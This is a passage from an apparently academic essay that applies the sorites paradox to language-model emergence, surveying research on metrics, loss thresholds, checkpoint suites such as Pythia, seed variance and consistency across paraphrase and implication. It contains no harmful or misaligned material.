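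The two sides also disagree about how large a jump must be to count as sudden. One index of emergence divides the full range of a family's scores by the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the index is 8.5. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues required an index above 100, but argue that values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. They think that even 8.5 suggests a jump. "Sudden" seems to be a vague predicate itself, and a research team that picks a cutoff is choosing one way to make it precise.

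### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether continuous measures always remove the jump. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and evaluated checkpoints from each run on 12 benchmarks. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average prediction error during the main phase of training.

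A small model trained for a long time may have the same loss as a large model trained briefly. The two would be far apart on a graph against size but share a position on a graph against loss. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss also performed nearly the same, so the checkpoints of all three models fell on a single curve for each benchmark. Plotting against loss therefore combines the size series and the training series into one ordering, by how well a model predicts text.

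Performance improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, all stayed close to chance on these four.

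For the two exams Du and colleagues compared three measures. Accuracy is the discontinuous one. The probability that the model gives to the correct option is continuous, and so is the Brier score, which they define as

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)².

Here n is the number of questions, qᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect model scores 0. On a question with four options, a model that gives each of them 0.25 scores

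(1 − 0.25)² + 3 · (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75.

The models began to beat guessing on all three measures at about the same loss. Their Brier score was already falling before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this early fall did not reflect progress on the exam. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly over the four options, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows none of the answers. Only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, and the models did not reach one until their loss had fallen to the threshold.

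Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LaMDA. By their reading, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tests where Schaeffer and colleagues had reported smooth improvement. This reading is tentative because they had to infer how the earlier team had scaled the Brier score.

Another smooth measure has a similar weakness. An earlier study tracked how well models predicted the correct options in BIG-Bench and found steady improvement. Du and colleagues point out that the models also got better at predicting the wrong options, and that the two curves began to separate only late in training. A model can learn what exam answers look like without learning which one is right. Continuous measures can therefore also mislead, by showing gradual progress in something other than the ability being studied.

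Du and colleagues' results are good evidence against the claim that a smoother measure always removes the turning point. But a turning point is not necessarily a jump. They describe performance above chance as

f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f increases as the loss falls. In their data, performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. A checkpoint at 2.21 guesses, and a checkpoint at 2.19 does barely better than guessing. The graph has a corner where improvement begins, but no gap between neighbouring points. Wei and colleagues' claim about prediction survives, since nobody could have foreseen the rise by extending the flat part of the curve. Tolerance survives too, because no two neighbours near the threshold differ noticeably in what they can do.

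The value of 2.2 isn't universal either. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so the same loss may correspond to different levels of skill in different families. Berti and colleagues also cite two models that predicted text equally well but performed very differently on later tasks, after a change in the kind of text they had to handle.

### Conclusions of later work

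Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of models, reaches this conclusion. It points to sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations within single training runs. It says that researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

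Some of the strongest evidence that Berti and colleagues survey concerns factual knowledge. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and trained models on the mixture. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that level, they began to learn the facts. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is continuous, so scoring whole answers can't explain them. But these results compare different data mixtures and model sizes, so they don't show how quickly a single model learns a single fact.

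Evidence on the other side comes from Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed public results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition in Wei and colleagues' definition. The curves were continuous and sometimes fell as models became larger. But many developers trained these models, using many different recipes. A curve through all of them could be smooth even if every family had a jump, because the jump might come at 7 billion parameters in one family and at 30 billion in another. Even among training runs that differ only in their random seed, some can succeed at a size where others fail.

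*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, defines emergence relative to a sequence of models, a distribution of test questions and a measure. The question of whether arithmetic emerges suddenly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which models and which score. Even with these specified, an apparent jump might come from the measure, from a transition that is steep but not discontinuous in networks of finite size, or from the formation of a new mechanism inside the network.

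Other writers think that performance curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) hold that an ability is emergent only if the network has organised itself so that a simpler description, at a higher level than its individual parameters, is enough to explain what it does. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that debates about measures and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence. In his example, the ability to recognise cats belongs to a network as a whole and to no single artificial neuron. This may well be right, but it is a different sense of "emergent". What matters for a sorites series is whether an ability appears suddenly, and a network could gradually acquire an ability that is emergent in Havlík's sense.

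### Averages that hide jumps

A smooth curve doesn't show that anything developed smoothly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 facts during training, and learns each one completely at a single moment. Let tᵢ be the moment at which it learns fact i. The share of facts that it knows at time t is

A(t) = (number of facts with tᵢ ≤ t) / 1,000.

If the moments are spread evenly over the run, A(t) rises in an almost straight line, in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher who plots only the average will see steady progress, even though the model learned each fact all at once. If the model instead learned all the facts slowly and at the same time, the average of its probabilities could follow the same line.

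Michaud and colleagues built a general theory on this idea, the quantization model of scaling. They propose that language models learn many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the smooth fall in the loss is the sum of these small jumps. Larger models learn more of the skills. Schaeffer and colleagues found this hypothesis interesting because a task that requires several skills might then become possible only in larger models, which are more likely to have all of them.

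*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives the theory experimental support. It reports that capabilities appeared sharply both during training and across model sizes, even when the measure was the probability of the correct token. That measure is continuous and involves no long answers, so the formula pᵏ can't explain the result. The sharp changes occurred as the models learned particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Intervening on a small set of the components responsible brought out a capability earlier than ordinary training would have. This suggests that the model already had much of what the capability required and lacked only a small part. The larger models did better because they learned such patterns faster on average.

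Evidence about individual linguistic skills is harder to interpret. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) presents a method that splits the loss on each example into components, one for each of several directions in which training can move the parameters. Examples whose components changed in similar ways formed clusters that corresponded to grammatical constructions. In one cluster, where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, the total loss fell smoothly but one component dropped suddenly. In another case, a change that helped with one cluster made another worse. One of these clusters contained noun phrases that rename something just mentioned, as in "Bern, the Swiss capital", and the other contained phrases that look similar but have a different grammatical role, such as items in a list.

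When improvements and setbacks partly cancel, the total can change slowly even though its parts change fast. But the total loss on these examples measured how well the model predicted them, and it improved gradually. The sudden changes appeared only after the researchers chose how to divide up the loss. A dispositionalist could reasonably say that the skill developed smoothly. A representationalist has more reason to care about a hidden breakthrough, although a component of the loss isn't in itself a representation of anything.

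To tell sudden from gradual learning, a researcher would ideally track single items with a continuous measure. She could record the probability of "Switzerland" after "Bern is a city in" at many closely spaced checkpoints, and do the same for other wordings. If the probability goes from near zero to near one between two checkpoints, the jump isn't caused by exact-match scoring or by averaging across items. Even then, the change is sudden only relative to the spacing of the checkpoints.

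### When an all-or-nothing score is appropriate

Exact match suits some tasks better than partial credit does, because those tasks are all-or-nothing. Someone who dials only nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly doesn't reach the person they are calling. If the question is whether a model can supply working phone numbers, p¹⁰ is the right quantity, and the ability itself rises steeply. The average number of correct digits measures a different ability. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure arguably depends on what people care about, and they knew of no research on whether human judgements of ability have thresholds of this kind.

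This problem is especially acute for belief, because having a belief involves many answers that fit together. Suppose a test consists of ten statements, such as "Bern is in Switzerland", and their negations. A model that answers "true" to all twenty gets half of them right, and so, on average, does a model that tosses a coin. If each statement and its negation are scored as a pair, and a pair counts only when both answers are right, the first model scores zero and the second about 25%. The first model contradicts itself on every pair, which the score for single answers doesn't reveal. Consistency is a relation between answers, so a measure of it has to cover several answers together, and here the all-or-nothing score measures the capacity itself.

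Suppose a model answers ten connected questions about Bern and gets each one right with probability 0.8. If its answers are independent, it will get all ten right about 11% of the time. If they all depend on a single piece of stored information, which the model either retrieves or doesn't, they will be right or wrong together, and it will get all ten right up to 80% of the time. The rate of perfect sets can therefore rise during training because individual answers become more accurate or because the answers are more often right or wrong together. Only the second is an improvement in coherence, and a researcher can detect it by comparing the observed rate with p¹⁰, the rate expected if the answers were independent and each had probability p of being right.

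It is less clear that belief requires a perfect set of answers. People who believe that Bern is in Switzerland occasionally make mistakes about it, and Schwitzgebel's test for belief requires only that a model rarely deny the proposition or its plain consequences. But a lenient requirement can also produce a steep curve. Suppose that a model must answer at least 90 of 100 independent questions correctly. A model with a 0.85 chance of answering each question correctly will pass about 10% of the time, and one with a 0.95 chance will pass about 99% of the time.

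The number of questions also matters. A model that has a 0.95 probability of answering each question correctly will get ten independent questions all right about 60% of the time, but a hundred less than 1% of the time. Even at 0.99, it will get all hundred right only about 37% of the time. A researcher who requires a hundred connected answers will therefore find the capacity at a later checkpoint than one who requires ten.

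## Do model families and training checkpoints form a sorites series?

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because no model exists between one that lacks it and one that has it. The two arguments about belief, one about size and one about training, depend on the assumption that their series have no such gaps. Every training run produces a new network at each update, but developers save only a small fraction of these networks. Nobody has trained more than a few of the models in the size series.

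### Pythia

The best-known public approximation to both series is Pythia, a suite of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The paper *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the suite now also includes models with 14 and 31 million. All were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model goes through 143,000 updates of 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each), or about 300 billion tokens in total. The developers saved 154 checkpoints per model: the random starting network, the network after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 updates, and then one after every 1,000 updates. Because the data order is the same, a researcher can compare different sizes after training on the same text, or follow one size through training.

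The steps in size are large. Going by their names, each model is between 1.4 and 2.6 times as big as the one before. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and back. Doing so makes the steps more uneven. The 70M model has about 19 million other parameters and the 160M model has about 85 million, roughly 4.5 times as many. In the sorites about baldness, the same step would take a man from 19,000 hairs to 85,000, a change everyone could see.

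Other things change along with size. The 410M model has 24 layers, or successive stages of calculation, but the 1.0B model has only 16, each twice as wide. The learning rate, which controls how large each update is, falls from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the two largest. Because every model trains on the same 300 billion tokens, the 14M model gets over 20,000 tokens per parameter and the 12B model only 25. A developer could keep this ratio constant only by training the larger models on more text, so no recipe can fix both the ratio and the amount of text while size varies.

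Training comes much closer to the ideal. It has 143,000 steps, more than the 99,999 in the argument about baldness, and each one is tiny. Pythia was trained with Adam, an update rule that normally moves each parameter by no more than roughly the learning rate, which is at most about 0.0001 in the 12B model.

The saved checkpoints are much further apart, since they include only about one in a thousand of the network's states during training. Only the first three are separated by single updates, and at that stage the network still produces more or less random text. Researchers usually skip most of the later checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is nearly 10,000 updates at Pythia's batch size.

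With Pythia, though, a researcher could fill in the gaps, because the data, their order and the training code are public. She could restart from a saved checkpoint and save the network after every update. Biderman and colleagues did something similar when they retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs on text with mostly feminine pronouns, to see whether this would reduce gender bias.

### Newer suites

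DataDecide and Olmo 3, both led by the Allen Institute for AI, are more recent. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text, with three random seeds each.

| Suite | Sizes | Factor between neighbouring sizes | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters | 1.4 to 2.6 | 154 per model |
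| DataDecide | 14, from 4 million to 1 billion | about 1.5 on average | over 30,000, from 1,050 runs |
| Olmo 3 | 2, with 7 billion and 32 billion | 4.6 | all intermediate checkpoints |

DataDecide has the finest steps in size, but its largest model has a billion parameters. Every model is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models are trained on more text.

Olmo 3 is nearly useless as a series of sizes, but its training series ends with a far more capable model than Pythia's does. A version of the 32B model that reasons step by step gets 86% on the MMLU exam, where random guessing would get about 25%. Someone who doubts that Pythia's final models have beliefs might be less sceptical about this one.

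But the route to that model is less uniform. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, a second of 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and a third that teaches the model to handle long documents. Further stages then turn the result into a chatbot or a reasoning model. A change of stage need not make any single update large, but the updates before and after it follow different training recipes. For the 32B model, the developers also ran the second stage twice in parallel and merged the two results into one model. This merger isn't a training update, and just before it the series has two last members instead of one.

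Alibaba's Qwen 3 comes in more sizes, including 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but like most open models it lacks public checkpoints from the middle of training. Ettinger and colleagues note that for the 32B version, even the base model, from before the chatbot training, is unavailable.

### Neighbouring sizes and neighbouring updates

A model family would still differ from a series of training checkpoints if the steps in size were smaller, because each model would come from a separate training run. No parameter in one Pythia model corresponds to any particular parameter in the next size up.

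Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much separately trained models of about the same size disagree. Their measure compares the models' individual predictions with a pooled prediction that averages them:

disagreement = average loss of the models − loss of the pooled prediction.

If all the models predict the same thing, pooling changes nothing and the disagreement is zero. In several public families, including Pythia and DataDecide, the disagreement shrank in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between about 0.12 and 0.20. Making the models ten times as large therefore reduces the disagreement by only between a quarter and a little over a third. Disagreement was much lower between runs that branched off from the same partly trained network, and the more training they had shared, the lower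 it was. Networks one update apart are an extreme case, because they share all their training except that update.

This limits what a finer series of sizes can achieve. Let μ(N) be the average score of models with N parameters, and let σ be the standard deviation between random seeds, which for simplicity is the same at both sizes. If two models have N and N′ parameters and come from separate runs, their expected squared difference is

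(μ(N′) − μ(N))² + 2σ².

As N′ approaches N, only the first term disappears. For some of the text collections in DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks among models with a billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two models of exactly the same size would typically differ by about 2.8 points. This difference is small, but adding intermediate sizes can't reduce it.

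The two series can also give very different pictures of one ability. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, gave Pythia models a short story in which Mary reads a list of three nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the same list again. They scored each noun by

1 − (loss on its second appearance / loss on its first),

which is near 0 if the model ignores the earlier list and near 1 if it fully expects the repetition. Among finished models, size made little difference. Those above 31 million parameters scored nearly 100%, and the two smallest scored around 80%. Training made a large difference. The score began to rise after about 1 billion tokens and in the larger models levelled off at about 4 billion.

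The transition that Armeni and colleagues call sudden took 3 billion tokens, or about 1,400 updates, which is enough for a long sorites series. It looks sudden on a graph that covers 300 billion tokens. Only about three of their 18 checkpoints cover the transition, so their data can't show whether the ability grew evenly or in a few short bursts.

### Two outcomes at one size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that differences between seeds can be much more than noise around a common level of ability. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, so that a network had to have learned a method that works beyond the lengths it had practised. The networks wrote the answer backwards and received hints marking the position of each digit, which made the task easier. The researchers trained 200 networks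 of each size, which differed only in their seed.

At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well on the longer sums, others doing badly, and few in between. A researcher who trains only one network per size may get one from the lower cluster at one size and one from the upper cluster at the next, and will then see a jump. With different seeds, she may see a steady rise. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in a similar counting task, with the same data and settings.

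Across all 200 addition networks, the change was mostly gradual. The most common result jumped at a particular size, but the average result, the share of networks with at least 20% accuracy, and the average score of those networks all rose more smoothly.

Since these scores counted only perfect answers, the two clusters could have been a product of the scoring, like some of the jumps in the dispute over emergent abilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried a continuous measure. For each sum x in the test set X, they took the loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer, and then averaged over all the sums:

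error = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ loss(xᵢ).

The researchers measured each network's error on its worst token because most tokens are easy, and an average would hide the rare mistakes. This error changes continuously as a network's predictions change, yet the two clusters remained, both with this measure and with the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token.

One change was abrupt even across the whole population. Highly successful networks first appeared at three layers when the researchers added layers, and at two heads per layer when they added attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier tokens. Zhao and colleagues take these points to mark the minimum capacity the task requires, though most seeds began to succeed only at larger sizes. But networks with two and three layers are not close neighbours, and no network can have a number of layers in between.

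Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost far too much, so the researchers started with two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They assigned random weights to the final attention layer and the output head, which turns internal activations into scores for tokens. They then retrained all the parameters on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 reinitialisations for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for what seem to be the runs with the larger model.

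When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5B models scored close to zero because they didn't produce a valid answer. At 10% they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better, which the 1.5B models already did at 10%. The smaller models also split in their loss on the exam questions, though not in their loss on the training text. A statistical test of the split in exam loss rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

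These results are limited evidence of what the models know. Guessing scores 25%, so a model could join the upper cluster by learning to reply with one of the letters A to D, whether or not it knew the answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the split to learning the format. The reinitialised models also inherited most of their parameters from the same original, so they are a poor substitute for runs that differed from the beginning of training.

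The researchers' experiment on grammar is more relevant to belief, because there the two clusters corresponded to two rules. They trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences gave evidence about which was right. In a setting where 90% of these sentences favoured the correct rule, networks with three layers scored around 70% and formed one cluster. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, meaning that they applied the wrong rule every time.

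In that experiment, the deeper networks became more systematic, but the seed determined which rule they followed. It would be a stretch to count following a rule this consistently as believing it, but if we did, two six-layer networks could hold opposite beliefs. Size might therefore matter more for whether a network has beliefs at all than for whether it believes that p.

### Random seeds in full training runs

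Addition with hints and sentences about unicorns are very different from ordinary language modelling. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide a check on full training runs in *PolyPythias*. They retrained five small Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters) with nine new seeds each, giving ten runs per size including the originals. The seeds changed both the starting parameters and how the text was divided into batches.

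Average accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters, and in both the loss spiked and performance suddenly fell. The linguistic information that probes could read from the models' activations also developed similarly across seeds. This is some evidence that the two clusters found for addition are not typical of everything that models learn.

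Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models choose evenly among four options, they agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62% of questions. Two networks of the same size and nearly the same accuracy would then answer more than a third of the questions differently. Many of these answers are presumably guesses, since the models are small. Still, whether a Pythia model with 160 million parameters gives a particular answer would often depend on which one is tested.

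Within a single run, a network's agreement with its own final answers kept increasing through the later part of training. But at every size except 410 million parameters, accuracy fell at some point between updates 10,000 and 100,000, and it fell most in the smallest models. Further training can therefore remove an ability, whereas adding grains to a heap never turns it back into a non-heap. The sorites argument doesn't require steady progress, but a philosopher on a forced march through such a run might have reason to change her verdict more than once.

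The models in these runs are too small to show whether clusters form in abilities that only large models have. On the harder tests, models of every size in the study did no better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten 7B models with different seeds, but those checkpoints are not public. DataDecide's three seeds per size are too few to reveal a cluster.

### If size does not decide

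If two networks have the same size, training text and recipe, but only one can add 40-digit numbers, then size doesn't decide whether a network has this ability. For this ability, a series of networks ordered by size therefore fails the first condition for a sorites series, which requires a decisive dimension.

An invented example shows how badly the argument can go wrong. Take 101 sizes and train one network at each. At the smallest size the chance of acquiring some ability is 0%, at the next it is 1%, then 2%, and so on up to 100%. Let pᵢ be the chance at size i. The probability that network i lacks the ability and its larger neighbour has it is

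(1 − pᵢ) · pᵢ₊₁.

The larger neighbour gains the ability on about 17 of the 100 steps. Since the series starts without the ability and ends with it, the larger neighbour also loses it on about 16 steps. The premise that no single step matters is then false for about 17 steps, but this has nothing to do with vagueness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "line-drawing" version of the paradox, based on the inference that if the first member of a series lacks a property and the last has it, some member must be the first to have it. The invented example does have a smallest network with the ability, but its size is an accident, and a second experiment with new seeds would very likely give a different size.

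Each network in an actual family has a definite seed, so knowing a network's size is enough to identify it. A defender of the series of sizes could reply that, in this sense, size does decide. But position in any list decides in the same sense, even if the list is 101 people in alphabetical order. Using the same seed number throughout doesn't help, since Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting parameters it produces at different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

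One way to repair the series is to order training recipes, rather than individual networks, by their chance of producing a network with the ability. The predicate then becomes something like "usually produces believers". This order may differ from the order of size. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, wider networks were for a while less likely to succeed, although the successful ones kept improving. Small differences in probability are also hard to measure. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error of an estimate is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 seeds and about 16 with ten.

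The repaired series also changes the subject from individual networks to training recipes. A recipe with a 50% chance of producing an ability need not produce any network that half has it. If the results form two separate clusters, half the networks may clearly have the ability and the other half may clearly lack it. The recipe is then a borderline case of "usually produces adders", even though no network is a borderline adder. Averaging over seeds would still give a smooth curve, so a researcher who wants to know whether some network could be a borderline believer has to look at individual networks.

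The other option is to follow a single training run update by update. With the seed and the order of the data fixed, the number of updates determines every parameter. A different run may acquire the same ability earlier or later, but that is no objection, because the argument about heaps also fixes the arrangement of the grains. Unlike networks of neighbouring sizes, networks one update apart differ by only one small change.

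### Constructing smaller steps

A small change to the parameters could still have a large effect on behaviour. If one update ever did this, a researcher could divide it further. Let θₜ and θₜ₊₁ be the parameters before and after the update, and define

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θₜ + λθₜ₊₁,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the output probabilities depend continuously on the parameters. (Models that send tokens to different sub-networks can be an exception.) A model can only read a limited number of tokens at a time, so although the number of possible inputs is enormous, it is finite. It follows that for any margin, however small, a finite number of values of λ is enough to ensure that neighbouring networks never differ by more than that margin in any probability on any input.

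So it is always possible to satisfy the condition of small steps. The argument doesn't even need the two networks to be one update apart, only to have the same architecture. But if they come from separate runs, the networks in between may not work. Let a tiny network compute

f(x) = a₁ · max(0, b₁x) + a₂ · max(0, b₂x).

With a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = −1, the network returns x for every input. Swapping the two units, so that a₁ = b₁ = −1 and a₂ = b₂ = 1, gives a network that does the same. But halfway between these two networks all four parameters are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. Two language models from separate runs may likewise have organised similar abilities in incompatible ways. Merging was more likely to work for Olmo 3's developers, because the two runs they merged had started from the same trained model.

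Failed intermediates don't invalidate a series that runs from a random network to a trained one, since it has to begin with networks that can't do anything. They matter more between two capable models. If a series starts with a capable model, passes through models that produce nonsense and ends with another capable model, we can't learn from it how the second became more capable than the first.

For size, *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build intermediate models that work. The researchers removed roughly every second layer from the 4B base model of Qwen 3, leaving a "student" with 2.7 billion parameters. They trained the student on 2.1 billion tokens to match the original's predictions and, layer by layer, its internal activations, so that each student layer could stand in for the block of original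 layers it replaced. They then put the original blocks back one at a time, without further training. Each replacement produces a model that is only a few per cent larger than the previous one and shares nearly all its parameters.

Average accuracy on ten classification tasks rose smoothly from the student to the original, and the researchers found the same pattern with Qwen 3 8B and with Pythia and Llama models. The rise was less smooth on tasks where the model had to write out an answer. The intermediate models did about as well as models of the same size that the researchers had trained individually, and did better at the larger sizes.

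The result depends heavily on how the series is built. When Kangaslahti and colleagues removed layers from the original without training a student, classification accuracy fell close to chance at around 3 billion parameters. When they chose which layers to remove using either of two published methods, the model lost almost all its ability to write out correct answers after only a few layers were gone. In another comparison, they started the student from random parameters instead of the original's, and putting the original layers back then brought almost no improvement. But replacing every layer restores the original model, so nearly all of the improvement in that series has to come near the end. Three series with the same final model and similar steps in size can therefore show a smooth rise, an early collapse or a late jump.

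Even the successful method produces only part of a series from a clear non-case to a clear case. It works only if the student already has some skill at the task, so the series can't start from a model that clearly lacks the ability.

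## Does consistency grow steadily with scale and training?

Researchers have measured consistency across model sizes and during training, and the results depend on the kind of consistency. Larger models generally answer more consistently across rewordings of a question. There is no such clear trend for negation and implication, and a model that can produce a fact in one question format often fails to produce it in another.

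A model is consistent across paraphrases if it gives the same answer to "Which country is Bern in?" and "Bern is a city in what country?" It is consistent under negation if it accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" and rejects "A golden retriever is not a dog". It is consistent under implication if, having accepted that a golden retriever is a dog, it also accepts that a golden retriever is a mammal. It is consistent across formats if, for example, it answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" and also picks Paris from a list of four cities.

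Consistent answers need not be true. A model that always places Bern in Austria, however the question is worded, is consistent, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence and accuracy as separate standards for belief. But many tests count a set of answers as consistent only if all of them are correct, which makes it hard to tell whether a larger model has become more coherent or has just learned more facts.

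### Rewording a question

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models, including six from the Qwen 3 family with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics, GSM8K and MATH-500. Another model wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the question's meaning. Human annotators compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers switched off random sampling, so that a change in the answer had to come from the change in wording.

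They scored each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and each mathematical answer as correct or incorrect. The table gives the mismatch rate, which is the percentage of questions on which the score for the original wording differs from the most common score across all wordings. The last column gives the rate for the same models when they write out long step-by-step reasoning before answering.

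| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average | Average with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 17.1 | 10.1 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 9.1 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 | 15.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

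On average, the larger models are steadier, with or without reasoning. SimpleQA is an exception. Without reasoning, the smallest model looks the steadiest on SimpleQA, but it declined to answer about 90% of the questions in their original wording and got none right. With reasoning, it declined only 38%, and its mismatch rate rose to 28%. The rate with reasoning was 14% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and around 20% for the four larger models.

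Greater accuracy can also make a model look steadier. Suppose a model gets a proportion p of all wordings right, and its success on one wording of a question says nothing about its success on another. Two wordings of the same question will then get different scores with probability

2p(1 − p).

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy across the paraphrases was 58% for the smallest model and 89% for the largest. If each model's answers to different paraphrases were independent, these accuracies would give disagreement rates of 49% and 20%. Faghih and colleagues measured 23% and 9%, a little under half the predicted rates, and the same was true of the four models in between. The larger models were therefore more consistent on these problems by about as much as their accuracy alone would predict.

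TruthfulQA gives better evidence of growing coherence. A similar calculation with its three possible scores predicts that, if answers to different wordings were independent, they would disagree 58% of the time for the smallest model and 54% for the largest. The measured rates were 21% and 13%, so the larger model's answers depend more on one another than the smaller model's do.

Scoring answers as correct or incorrect also hides some inconsistency, because two different wrong answers count as the same. On GSM8K, the models' numerical answers to two randomly chosen wordings of the same question differed 42% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 11% at 32 billion. A person with a false belief tends to make the same mistake every time, so mistakes that vary with the wording suggest that the model has no settled belief.

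### Implication and inverse scaling

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They tested 12 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families with PROBCT, a set of consistency tests. These were base models, which have had no chatbot training, so the researchers looked at the probabilities of possible next words instead of asking questions.

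The test of forward implication gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "A golden retriever is a". Since every dog is a mammal, "mammal" should be an acceptable continuation if "dog" is. The probability q₂ that the broader word is acceptable should therefore be at least as high as the probability q₁ that the specific word is.

| Gemma-3 model | Average q₁ | Average q₂ | Average of q₂ − q₁ | Share of examples passed |
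|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 80% |
| 1 billion | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 65% |
| 4 billion | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 51% |
| 12 billion | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.24 | 45% |

The share of examples passed also fell in the other two families, from 69% to 50% in Llama-3 and from 83% to 64% in Qwen3. Machine-learning researchers call a decline in performance as models get larger "inverse scaling".

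Two steps lie between a model's raw output and these results. The first is calibration. The raw probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so "dog" and "mammal" cannot both have a probability near 1, although both are acceptable. Richardson and colleagues therefore convert the raw probability p of a word into a probability of being acceptable,

q = σ(logit(p) + H),

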